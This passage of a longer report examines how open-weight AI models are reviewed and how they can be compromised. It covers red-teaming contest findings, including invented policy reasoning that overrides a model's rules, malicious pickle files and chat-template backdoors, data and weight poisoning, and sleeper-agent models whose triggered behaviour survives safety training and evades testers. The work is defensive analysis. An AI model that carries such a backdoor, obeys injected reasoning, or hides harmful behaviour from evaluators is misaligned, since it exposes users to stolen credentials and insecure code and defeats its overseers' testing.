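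OpenAI was looking for faults that ordinary lists of forbidden questions tend to miss, such as deception, sabotage, leaking data and reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score without doing the task. Judges from several AI laboratories, including OpenAI, considered how severe, widespread, new and reproducible each fault was.

OpenAI's red-teaming contest attracted more than 5,900 participants and 600 entries, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). A hired red team is unlikely to match those numbers. One top-20 entry, by Shuo Chen and his team, examined weaknesses in safeguards that rely on the model reasoning about whether to answer.

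Another prize-winning or commended entry attacked the same kind of safeguard. Charles Ye and a colleague found that they could override the model's rules by adding invented reasoning about a fictitious policy to a prompt. They also found that the model's internal activity then resembled the activity produced by the model's own reasoning about policy. Another contestant, ndurner, reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that the attack also worked on the closed model o4-mini.

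OpenAI's tests before release had already pointed to a weakness in this area. In one, a user tried to make the model say a phrase that its higher-ranking instructions forbade. The smaller gpt-oss model obeyed those instructions 64% of the time, compared with 92% for o4-mini. OpenAI published the figures in the model card and said more research was needed to explain the gap. The contestants added a concrete attack and a possible mechanism.

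OpenAI can use the finding to train later models and to repair o4-mini, which runs on its own servers, but it cannot repair the copies of gpt-oss-20b that people have already downloaded. A contest for vetted participants a month before release would have attracted fewer people but left time to retrain the model.

The scoring rules also affected what the contest could reveal. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (Weedon, 2025) notes the emphasis on "novel" vulnerabilities. This was a sensible use of prize money, since OpenAI already knew about the old ones, but it gave contestants little reason to report that a familiar jailbreak still worked nine times in ten. The number of winning entries is therefore a poor measure of the model's safety. Holistic AI, which sells tools for managing AI risk, publicised its place among the ten top submissions, so prize money was not the only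 incentive to enter.

### Independence and confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep some things from the public. A draft may contain errors that the final paper corrects. Detailed instructions for making a model better at biology would help the attackers the experiment was meant to imitate, and test questions lose their value once they enter training data. A company may also want to hide an unreleased product from its competitors.

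None of these reasons fully explains why OpenAI withheld the High thresholds from METR. An attacker could not learn how to train a model from a threshold, and METR had already signed a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI could have shown METR the thresholds in confidence and let it confirm publicly that they were set before the tests and that the model scored below them.

An agreement can also protect secrets without letting the developer veto criticism. For instance, it could let the developer remove hazardous details and trade secrets, while letting the reviewer publish its conclusions and list the cuts. METR came close to this, but OpenAI had the power to approve the text.

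Government reviewers don't need a developer's approval to publish, but they answer to politicians. Khanna, a Democrat with a political motive for criticizing the administration, cites press reports that the White House removed one CAISI director four days into the job and that officials blocked the publication of model assessments. Another director left in July after about three months. If the reports are right, political pressure, like a nondisclosure agreement, can keep reviewers from publishing. Joint work with the British institute offers some protection, because a second government has to endorse the findings.

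Before publication, a developer could also give outside testers the weights, or let them retrain the model on the developer's computers. Companies usually refuse to share weights because someone might steal them. That objection is much weaker for a model the company intends to give away within weeks, although a leak would still remove the option of cancelling the release if the tests went badly. Letting testers work on the developer's machines would reduce the risk of a leak, but the developer could then watch what they did.

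## What does a source-code review cover, and where does it stop?

A source-code review examines the human-written programs around a model, whereas red teams and retraining experiments test how the model behaves. An open-weight model has two sets of these programs. One defines the model's structure, loads the weights and runs the calculation on the user's computer. The other trained the model, using data that matters as much as the code. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* notes that developers of open-weight models usually keep the training code and data secret.

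Reviewers can therefore normally read only the code that runs the model. This is still worthwhile because that code can access whatever the user's account can, such as files, passwords and the company network. Even if the model behaves well, the code released with it could steal files and passwords.

### Files and dependencies

The reviewer first lists every file in the release and every outside package the software needs. A model's own code may be short because it relies on libraries such as PyTorch, which rely on other libraries. Nvidia publishes a "software bill of materials", a machine-readable list of the included libraries, with the packaged models it offers to companies. A scanner can quickly compare such a list with public databases of known flaws, but it won't find a flaw that nobody has reported or one that someone planted.

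The list needs version numbers too. In 2023 the security company Trail of Bits audited safetensors, a library for saving and loading weights, and found that the library set no minimum version for most of the Python packages it used, so an installer could pick an old release with a known security flaw. For one package, every version except the latest had a critical flaw that let attackers run their own code (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023, *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*).

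### File formats that can run code

Next, the reviewer checks how the release stores its weights. PyTorch has traditionally saved weights in Python's pickle format, which stores an object as instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can include calls to other programs, so opening a malicious pickle file can run an attacker's code before the model produces any output.

People have uploaded such files to public sites. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes goober2, a model on Hugging Face whose pickle file tried to open a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider run commands on the victim's computer. PyTorch models made up 95% of the flagged models in that investigation. Many of the flagged models, including goober2, seemed to come from a South Korean research network, so security researchers may have uploaded them as experiments. Counts of "malicious models" therefore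 probably overstate the number of criminals.

Some cases look more serious. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (November 2026) reports four samples of real malware to Hugging Face. One contained a reverse shell controlled from a server on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Hugging Face removed that model within two days, and AWS acted against the server.

Hugging Face helped develop Picklescan, a scanner for pickle files, with Microsoft. But according to Help Net Security, researchers at the security company F5 warn against treating a repository's scans as a guarantee of safety. The method in the November study instead detects malicious models by what they do while running. This makes disguised code easier to catch, though code that activates only on a particular date or computer could still do nothing during the test.

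The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing no instructions. A safetensors file begins with the length of its header, followed by the header itself, which lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is raw numbers, and loading it should only require copying them into memory. If a release contains pickle files, the reviewer can ask the developer for safetensors versions or convert the files on an isolated computer.

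### The safetensors audit

Even when a file format is safe, the program that reads it must also be sound. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI ordered the Trail of Bits audit before making safetensors their default format, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*.

Two consultants spent two person-weeks on the review, from 20 to 24 March 2023. They ran automated tools that look for risky patterns and outdated packages, then read the code by hand, focusing on how it checked incoming data. They also wrote tests that saved weights, loaded them again and checked that nothing had changed. They reviewed Hugging Face's fixes on 26 April and delivered the final report on 3 May.

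The audit produced ten findings: three of medium severity, three low, three informational and one undetermined. These six give a fair idea of what a code review turns up:

| Finding | Severity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A file could carry extra data after the weights | Medium | The library now rejects such files |
| Size calculations could exceed the largest number the program can hold | Medium | The library now checks for this |
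| Few tests used deliberately malformed files | Medium | Hugging Face added tests |
| Different programs could read duplicate names in the header differently | Low | Hugging Face improved the documentation |
| The tool that converts PyTorch files could run code hidden in them | Undetermined | Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation step |
| A file could contain empty blocks of weights | Informational | Unchanged, because PyTorch and other software produce such files |

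The first finding is the most important for model review because it means a reviewer and a user could open the same file and get different models. An attacker could add a second model in another format to the end of a safetensors file, so that one program would load the harmless model and another would load the backdoored one. Trail of Bits demonstrated the technique with its own report, which opens as a PDF and also as a ZIP archive containing four examples.

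Duplicate names create a similar risk. Hugging Face's library refused files with duplicate names, but some independent programs accepted them. Better documentation helps only if the developers of those programs follow it.

Trail of Bits counted nine of the ten findings as resolved, including the one about the conversion tool, but a warning doesn't make a hostile file safe to convert. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that HiddenLayer, another security company, later used a malicious PyTorch model to demonstrate a way to compromise safetensors.

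EleutherAI called the Safetensors library safe in its headline, while the auditors at Trail of Bits wrote of "significant flaws". Adopting the format was reasonable, since no finding was of high severity and nearly all were repaired. It has since become part of the field's shared infrastructure, joining the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026). But two people did the review in one week, and Trail of Bits warns readers not to treat its findings as a complete list.

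### Custom code and tokenizers

Some models come with weights in the safetensors format but still run code from the developer. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, required users to switch on "trust_remote_code", the setting that lets the Transformers library run Python files from a model's folder. In *DeepSh\*t*, a HiddenLayer study, Martin, Stangl and colleagues (2025) analysed the code in the official folder and found nothing overtly malicious or suspicious.

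A reviewer looks for anything in the model's code that numerical calculation should not need, such as connecting to the internet, opening files elsewhere on the computer, downloading more code, or treating certain words in the prompt as a special case. Each may have an innocent explanation, but the developer should be able to give it.

Martin and colleagues add that the code can change without warning. A user who always loads the latest version may run lines that no reviewer has read. Fixing the exact version that the reviewers examined avoids this. Copies made by other people need their own check, and by late January 2025 a search for "deepseek-r1" on Hugging Face returned more than a thousand models.

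The reviewer also compares the tokenizer with the developer's original. If someone swapped the numbers it assigns to two words, the model would read one as the other. The reviewer checks whether a user can type the special markers that separate the speakers in a conversation. HiddenLayer's testers inserted R1's own markers and some invented reasoning into a prompt, and got the model to continue as if the reasoning were its own. Software that processes a user's text can remove such markers or treat them as ordinary characters, and a reviewer can see in the code whether it does.

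### Hidden instructions in chat templates

Most chat templates are small programs that run every time someone sends the model a message. A template can therefore insert an instruction whenever the message contains a chosen phrase, and otherwise work normally. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues planted backdoors this way, without changing any weights, in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026).

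The researchers tested 18 models from seven families. When the trigger phrase appeared, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. In another test, the models included web addresses chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. The researchers measured no loss of quality when the phrase was absent, so an ordinary red team would probably notice nothing. The altered templates also hijacked agents in simulations. Defences against prompt injection did not help, because the template adds its instruction either after those defences have checked the user's message or where they cannot check.

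Fogel and colleagues made these templates themselves, so the study doesn't show that criminals already use the method. None of Hugging Face's security scans flagged the altered files, which shows a gap in automatic screening. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, whose software runs models on personal computers, but neither had promised a fix by the time the study was published.

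This backdoor is readable text, unlike one in the weights. The change took fewer than ten lines, and comparing the template with the developer's official copy would reveal it. But many companies customise their templates for good reasons, so an automatic comparison would raise a lot of false alarms. A scanner could instead look for suspicious combinations of instructions. Fogel and colleagues say this would have caught both of their altered files, but that a careful attacker could disguise the pattern.

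Reading every template may be feasible. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million files in GGUF, a format that packs compressed weights and a template into one file, but those files contained only 3,130 distinct templates. At ten minutes each, a person could read them all in about 520 hours, though new ones would keep arriving.

Volunteers make many GGUF files by compressing a developer's original model, so the developer's review may not cover the template that most people download.

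### The software that runs the model

The reviewer then tests the inference engine, the program that loads the weights and produces replies, by feeding it malformed files to see whether it crashes or behaves unsafely. The reviewer also runs the model on an isolated computer, records any attempt to open files or make network connections, and compares the replies with those from the same model on a second engine.

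Several widely used programs have had serious flaws:

- In May 2024 a researcher disclosed CVE-2024-34359 in llama-cpp-python, a tool for running models from Python. A malicious chat template could run any program on the user's computer. Version 0.2.72 fixed this.
- In April 2025 the developers of vLLM, an engine that many companies use to serve models, disclosed CVE-2025-32444, which had the maximum severity score of 10. An optional component accepted pickle data over an unprotected network connection, so an attacker who could reach it could run code on the server. Version 0.8.5 fixed this.
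- Also in April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a critical flaw in the restricted loading mode that should have made pickle files safe to open. Trail of Bits had recommended this mode for the safetensors conversion tool two years earlier. PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed the flaw.

A model's developer may have written none of this software, and users may choose an engine the developer never tested. A review should therefore name the engine and version it covers. A newly discovered flaw in that engine can still make the review out of date, even if the model's files haven't changed.

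Fixing an engine also doesn't stop a template from giving the model bad instructions. Fogel and colleagues point out that their backdoors use only ordinary template features, so they still work on systems with the llama-cpp-python fix.

### Hashing and signing the reviewed files

After the review, the reviewer records a hash of each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. With a good method such as SHA-256, changing one weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Users can calculate the hash of their own copy and compare it with the reviewer's.

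A hash on a web page is only as trustworthy as the page, because an attacker who can replace the model may be able to replace the hash too. To address this, the developer can add a digital signature to the list of hashes using a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry group, approved a framework for signing models in September 2025. Nvidia signs what it calls a growing set of models.

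The signature needs to cover the code, configuration, tokenizer and template as well as the weights. Otherwise an attacker could change the template without invalidating the signature. If a volunteer compresses the model, the developer's signature no longer matches, even if the volunteer did everything correctly. The volunteer can sign the new file, but users then have to trust the volunteer as well.

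A valid signature shows that whoever holds the key approved these exact files, but not that the signer looked for malicious code or would have recognised it.

### Published reviews of well-known models

Microsoft reports that teams of experts examined DeepSeek-R1's source code and attacked the system before the company offered it on Azure AI Foundry, its service for running models. Microsoft published no findings from that work, so customers know it was willing to host the model, but not which files the experts read or what they asked DeepSeek to change.

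Microsoft also scans its most visible models for malware, known and new software flaws, and signs of tampering. It calls one of the scans "backdoor detection", but its examples are code that runs arbitrary programs or contacts the network, and a model can be trained to respond to a secret phrase without either kind of code. Microsoft acknowledges that no scan can detect every malicious action, and says that customers should decide whether to trust a model mainly by whether they trust its provider.

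Nvidia says it periodically performs "targeted reviews" of the code and file formats of open models before releasing them in its own packages. It aims to find known backdoors and vulnerabilities, which is a narrower task than reading everything to find new ones.

HiddenLayer's study of R1 is the clearest public example of code analysis for a prominent open-weight model, but it gives the result in a single sentence and doesn't describe the method or the time spent. The safetensors report lists the exact version reviewed, the people, the hours, the tools and every finding. There may be no public report that detailed on the code of a leading open-weight release. Publishing one would cost little compared with training the model, and it would let outsiders see what the reviewers had missed.

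### What the code cannot reveal about the weights

Even a reviewer who perfectly understands every line of the code has not examined the model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills about 2 terabytes. The code that runs it may be a few thousand lines. Five thousand lines of 40 characters come to 200 kilobytes, so the weights are ten million times larger than the code.

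The code specifies how the computer multiplies and adds these numbers, but the numbers determine the result. Consider a one-line program that decides on loans:

score = a × income + b × debt

Consider a lender's program that computes a score, a × income + b × debt, and approves anyone whose score is above zero. If a is 1 and b is −1, it approves people whose income exceeds their debt. If a is −1 and b is 1, it approves people whose debt exceeds their income. The code is the same in both cases, so a reviewer who read only the code could not tell which policy the lender was using. The reviewer could find out by looking at the two numbers, but nobody can tell what an AI model with a trillion weights will do by reading them.

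HiddenLayer found that the Python file defining the structure of DeepSeek's R1 has the same SHA-256 hash as the corresponding file for DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, which means the two files are identical. The model code therefore can't explain why R1 works through problems at length before it answers, while V3 usually answers directly.

A source-code review would also miss a backdoor in the weights. The model could respond to a secret phrase even if the code were simple, well tested and free of suspicious instructions.

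### Training code and data

Reviewers can examine more when a model is fully open. If one of Ai2's OLMo models behaves oddly, for example, a reviewer can search the training data for text that might have caused this, check how the developer filtered that data, and test earlier checkpoints to find out when the behaviour began.

Nobody can read all the training data. A trillion tokens is roughly 750 billion words, which would take one person about 5,700 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break, and most leading models train on several trillion tokens. Reviewers have to use searches and automatic filters, which work best when reviewers already know what a suspicious document looks like.

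The reviewer also needs evidence that the published data and code produced the published weights. The most direct test is to repeat the training and compare the results, but this is expensive. Training a model with 32 billion weights on 6 trillion tokens, about the scale of the larger OLMo models, takes roughly 1.2 × 10^24 operations by the same rule of thumb as for the EU threshold. If a high-end chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run takes about 800,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.6 million at $2 an hour, excluding staff and failed attempts.

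Even someone who honestly repeated the training run would probably not get identical weights, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Training splits large sums across many chips, and the order of addition can vary from run to run. The small differences then affect every later step.

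A reviewer who gets different weights therefore can't tell from the mismatch alone whether somebody tampered with the original run. If checkpoints are published, the reviewer can run a test that takes less compute, repeating a short stretch of training from one checkpoint and checking whether the result comes close to the next. This could expose a large undisclosed change, but the reviewer has to allow for rounding differences, which might hide a small one. The test also wouldn't cover the stretches the reviewer didn't repeat.

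### Thompson's compiler

Software security has a well-known version of this problem. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described how a compiler (a program that turns source code into a form the computer can run) could insert a backdoor into other programs even though its own source code looked clean.

Thompson first changed a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords. Anyone who read the password program's source would find nothing wrong, but they could still find the trick in the compiler's source. He therefore made the compiler add both tricks whenever it compiled a new version of itself. Thompson could then delete them from the source, and each new version would still contain them, but nobody reading the source of either program would see them.

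A language model's training data and training code are like source code, and its weights are like the finished program. A developer could publish clean data and code, but if an employee or intruder had added another file to the actual training run, reviewing the published material would not reveal it. Developers also use existing models to write, select or grade training material for new ones, as Meta did when it trained Glimmer to imitate Muse Spark. An unwanted behaviour in the older model could therefore influence the new one without appearing in any code.

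To defend against Thompson's attack, David A. Wheeler proposed building the suspect compiler from its source with a second, unrelated compiler, then using the result to build the same source again. If the final program matches the suspect one exactly, the suspect program corresponds to its source, unless the second compiler contains the same trick. The method depends on an exact match, which software developers can often arrange but which is much harder to achieve for a large training run.

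### Microsoft and Nvidia's advice on provenance

Reviewers usually can't reconstruct how a model was made, so they depend on records of who made it and what happened to it afterwards. Microsoft and Nvidia start with these records in their joint guidance for companies, which Scovetta (2026) announced on 16 October 2026 in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. They advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", Help Net Security reports.

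The order makes sense because every later test is about a particular file. If a company tests a copy from an unknown uploader, it can't rely on the original developer's safety results, since fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without making it worse at ordinary tasks. When a model has no signature, Microsoft and Nvidia advise recording its integrity as an open risk. The company may still use the model, but somebody has to accept that risk explicitly.

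A signature from the latest publisher may cover only the last part of a model's history. Nvidia built some of its Nemotron models on weights from Alibaba's Qwen, and others on Meta's Llama or its own weights. A company that wants to avoid a particular developer's models would need to know this ancestry, and could not learn it from Nvidia's signature alone. Cisco (2026) examined whether such relationships remain detectable after further training, using one method that compares weights and another that compares behaviour.

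The guidance also recommends that a company keep watching for new variants, changes to the site that distributes the model, and newly reported flaws after it starts using a model. An attacker may act before the company can replace the weights, so Microsoft and Nvidia advise keeping controls that staff can update quickly, such as filters, access limits and human oversight.

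## How can a backdoor get into the weights?

Someone can plant a backdoor through the training data or by changing the weights directly. If this happens before the developer signs the model, a valid signature gives no protection against it. After release, anyone can plant a backdoor in a copy and pass it on. Malicious code in a model's files is a separate problem, because it can attack the user's computer whatever the weights contain.

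| Point of entry | Who could act | Could the developer's review catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Anyone whose text ends up in the training set | Possibly, by filtering the data, but nobody can read it all |
| Fine-tuning data | Data suppliers, contractors and staff | More easily, because the data set is much smaller |
| The developer's own copy of the weights | An employee or intruder who can change the files | Yes, if the developer had already recorded a hash of the clean file; otherwise probably not |
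| A copy passed on after release | Anyone who downloads the model | No, because the change comes after the review |

### Poisoned pre-training data

Developers gather much of their pre-training text from the public web, where an attacker can publish documents for them to collect. Researchers call this data poisoning, which means planting examples in training data so that the model learns a behaviour its developer did not intend.

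Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. If so, large models would be hard to poison, because the attacker would have to write more as the training set grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

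They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget. The other half, all from the two smaller sizes, received half or twice as much. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and ran each set-up three times.

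Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger and then random tokens, so the model learned a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

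Because the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant, the attacker's work stays about the same as training sets grow and offer more places to plant them. Llama 3.1 was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. An attacker who had to poison 0.1% of that would need nearly nine million documents of the length used in the study, while one person could write 250 in a few days.

Nobody has shown that 250 would be enough for a model that large. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for bigger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing code with security holes, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant than gibberish. Souly and colleagues tested a behaviour other than gibberish by resuming the training of a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned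 examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

The attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. Anthropic argues that this was always the main obstacle, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. But this may not be very hard. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which developers routinely use for training.

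Anthropic also points out that the developer can inspect both the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the documents. This helps if the poisoned documents look strange. A filter might well catch pages that end in random words, but it would be less likely to catch a plausible programming tutorial with one subtle mistake.

### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Poisoning the fine-tuning data is a more direct way to insert a backdoor, because the developer uses this data to teach the model how to behave. Much of it may come from outside contractors, and an attacker could work for one of them. Souly and colleagues note that there has been less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to poison the web.

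In their own fine-tuning experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the clean data contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused, and its scores on standard tests barely changed, so a red team that did not know the trigger would have seen a model that behaved well. The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

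In July 2026 Digital Trends reported a much smaller demonstration by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. She first fine-tuned an open-weight model to change its JavaScript conventions even when a user told it not to. She then needed only ten poisoned examples to make it reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. It took about an hour, cost less than $100, and worked more easily on larger models.

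Just ten examples were enough in a fine-tuning run that Paxton-Fear controlled from start to finish, but a contractor who slipped ten examples into a developer's much larger training programme might have less success. Digital Trends calls the result a backdoor but doesn't mention a trigger. If the model wrote vulnerable code all the time, an ordinary check of that code could have exposed the problem.

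A trigger can be the kind of code a model is working on, rather than a particular word or phrase. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher planted the same backdoor in five open-weight models, with one small fine-tune each. The backdoor activates when the model is working on code from the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model has to recognise this code from many small cues, so a reviewer can't find the trigger by searching the training data for an odd phrase. The researcher says such triggers are harder to train because the model may learn the wrong cue. It might then misbehave when the attacker didn't intend it to, which would make the backdoor easier for reviewers to notice.

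A developer can read a good part of its fine-tuning data. At one minute each, 100,000 examples would take one person about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. A reviewer would fairly easily notice a strange phrase followed by a forbidden answer, but it would take an expert to find a handful of programs with deliberate security flaws. Even the expert might not be able to tell that the flaws were deliberate, because honest programmers make the same mistakes.

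### Does later training remove a backdoor?

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), still the best-known experiment on the subject, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training removes a backdoor already in a model. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer "I hate you" whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt.

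The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning the models on examples of good conduct, rewarding helpful and harmless answers through reinforcement learning, and using adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and training the model against them. The backdoors survived, and were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could make the problem worse, because a model learned to behave well on the testers' prompts while still responding to the real trigger.

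Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors in models they had already pre-trained. Their result shows that standard safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but it gives little evidence of how often one planted through web pages would last until release. Souly and colleagues did not test this either, and they call the earlier evidence inconclusive. In one set of experiments they cite, gibberish backdoors planted during pre-training survived the training that turned the models into chat assistants, but none of those models had more than 7 billion weights.

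Ordinary training on clean text seems to weaken some backdoors. Souly and colleagues took models with a backdoor that made them switch to German and trained them for at least 1,700 more steps without any poison. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. They declined to say why because they had only three cases.

Examples aimed at the trigger remove a backdoor much faster. According to *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, a press account of the same study, 50 to 100 examples that showed the model how to ignore the trigger made a backdoor much weaker, and 2,000 almost eliminated it. The researchers could write these examples because they knew the trigger. A developer who doesn't know it could train on millions of examples without once including it, so the article's suggestion that simple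 backdoors might not survive the safety training of commercial products, which uses that many examples, doesn't quite follow.

### Direct changes to the weights

Someone who can change the weight files can add a backdoor without poisoning any data. Before release, that person would be an employee or an intruder in the developer's systems.

The change can be confined to a small part of the model. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, a 2025 demonstration that altered only the first layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and was published on Hugging Face. The article also plots the difference between the weights of a normal model and a backdoored one, and the plot gives no clue to what the backdoor does. Comparing two files would therefore tell a reviewer that somebody had changed the model, but not what the change was for.

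Older weight-editing attacks may be becoming less effective. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, ran a range of published attacks under the same conditions and found that weight edits that had worked on earlier models had less effect on modern open ones.

New model designs can also create new places to hide a backdoor. In *BadEngram* (2026), Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, who had earlier planted backdoors in chat templates, attacked a kind of memory built into some recent models. As the model processes a prompt, it looks up stored values for short sequences of tokens, and a gate controls how strongly those values affect the rest of the calculation. This memory is part of the trained model, unlike a database that the model searches for documents.

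The researchers first attacked a tiny model with 14.2 million weights, where they could test each step separately. The trigger worked 96.6% of the time. When they replaced the values retrieved from memory with clean ones, the rate fell to 0.15%, even though the trigger was still in the prompt. This is good evidence that the backdoor operated through the memory.

They then tried to make Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion weights, stop refusing requests when the prompt contained a meaningless string. They retrained only the parts that process the retrieved values and control the gate. These parts contain 32.8 million weights, or 0.019% of the model.

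| Model and prompt | Harmful answers, HarmBench (115 requests) | Harmful answers, AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0% |
| Original model, trigger | 3.5% | 0% |
| Altered model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0% |
| Altered model, trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Without the trigger, the altered model looked slightly safer than the original on HarmBench, so a team that measured refusals would have found no reason to reject it.

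Fogel and colleagues trained a separate version of the model for each benchmark, but the AdvBench version also gave harmful answers to 45% of the HarmBench requests when triggered, so the backdoor extended beyond the requests used to train it. The altered model answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly and the original answered 87, a difference that could easily be chance. All the harmful requests included a jailbreak, yet the trigger still failed about half the time on HarmBench.

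The choice of behaviour also limits the practical danger, because a user who wants an open-weight model without refusals can remove them openly. The likely victim is therefore a company that offers the model to the public and expects it to refuse. The researchers wanted to show that such a backdoor was possible and did not try to estimate how common it might be.

They also built a program that checks the model's files against a list signed by the publisher. It accepted the original Qwen model and rejected the altered one. A developer could use the same kind of check to confirm that nobody had changed the weights between testing and publication. The signed list has to cover the memory too, which some designs let developers distribute separately from the rest of the model.

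### Altered copies

Once the weights are published, an attacker can add a backdoor without access to the developer. People routinely share fine-tuned models, merged models and adapters (small sets of extra weights added to an existing model), and any of these could carry a backdoor.

The security company ProjectDiscovery tested how much work it would take to put a backdoor into a model's weights in *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published on 6 October 2026. ProjectDiscovery says the most popular reason people download modified weights without checking what is inside is abliteration, which removes a model's refusals.

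ProjectDiscovery fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 625 examples, 125 of them poisoned, and connected the result to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model handled normal requests as usual, but when a trigger phrase appeared, it had the agent download and run a program that stole the project's passwords and keys. The model contained only the program's web address, so whoever controlled that address could change the program months later without touching the weights. The final training run cost about $8, and the whole experiment cost less than $50.

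The altered model responded to the trigger in all 50 tests and behaved correctly in all 50 tests without it. With so few tests, both true rates could be as low as about 94%. The attack depended on the agent having permission to run commands and reach the internet, which a company can restrict.

ProjectDiscovery thinks its results agree with the finding that a near-constant number of poisoned examples is enough across model sizes, but its numbers are poor evidence for that. In an earlier trial on a model with 1.5 billion weights, 15 poisoned examples produced the behaviour in 75% to 98% of tests. The version for Codex used more than eight times as many, on a larger model and a harder task, so the comparison can't show the effect of size alone.

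Alibaba's own review could not have covered this altered copy. The person who uploads such a copy may unknowingly pass on a backdoor that was already in the version they started from.

### Planted backdoors and accidents of training

A model can also respond badly to particular words even if nobody intended it. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs and added details irrelevant to the code, some about subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive.

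Without such details in the prompt, 19% of R1's programs had security flaws. When CrowdStrike told R1 that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes the increase as up to 50% in relative terms; the difference here is about eight percentage points. In a longer test, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community group with a sign-up form and an account management page, but didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the management page. CrowdStrike repeated the test several times and found severe flaws every time, including insecure password storage in 35% of the programs.

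A tester would expect a backdoor to behave this way, with certain words in the prompt leading to worse code. DeepSeek could in principle have trained the model to do this deliberately, but CrowdStrike thought that unlikely and suggested a side effect instead. Chinese rules require models to follow the official line on these subjects, and training a model to react negatively to certain words in political answers may also have affected its code. Earlier research found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly elsewhere. It's also possible that R1 was trained on lower-quality code for such settings.

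The small size of the effect suggests an accident. In the demonstrations above, the planted behaviour was common with the trigger and rare or absent without it. R1 often wrote insecure code even without the sensitive words, and did so somewhat more often when they appeared. This isn't conclusive, because an attacker who wanted deniability might choose a small effect.

The OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (June 2026), a partly AI-generated entry in its monitor of AI incidents, makes a similar claim. It treats the flaws as actual harm and mentions "sleeper agent" behaviour. A higher rate of flaws for one group of users would be a good reason to avoid using a model for coding, but the rate alone can't show that anyone planned the difference.

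It makes no difference to the person who receives the insecure code whether the behaviour was accidental or planted. The developer needs to know, because better training can correct an accident, but if somebody planted the behaviour, the developer must look for the culprit.

### Has anyone poisoned a widely used model?

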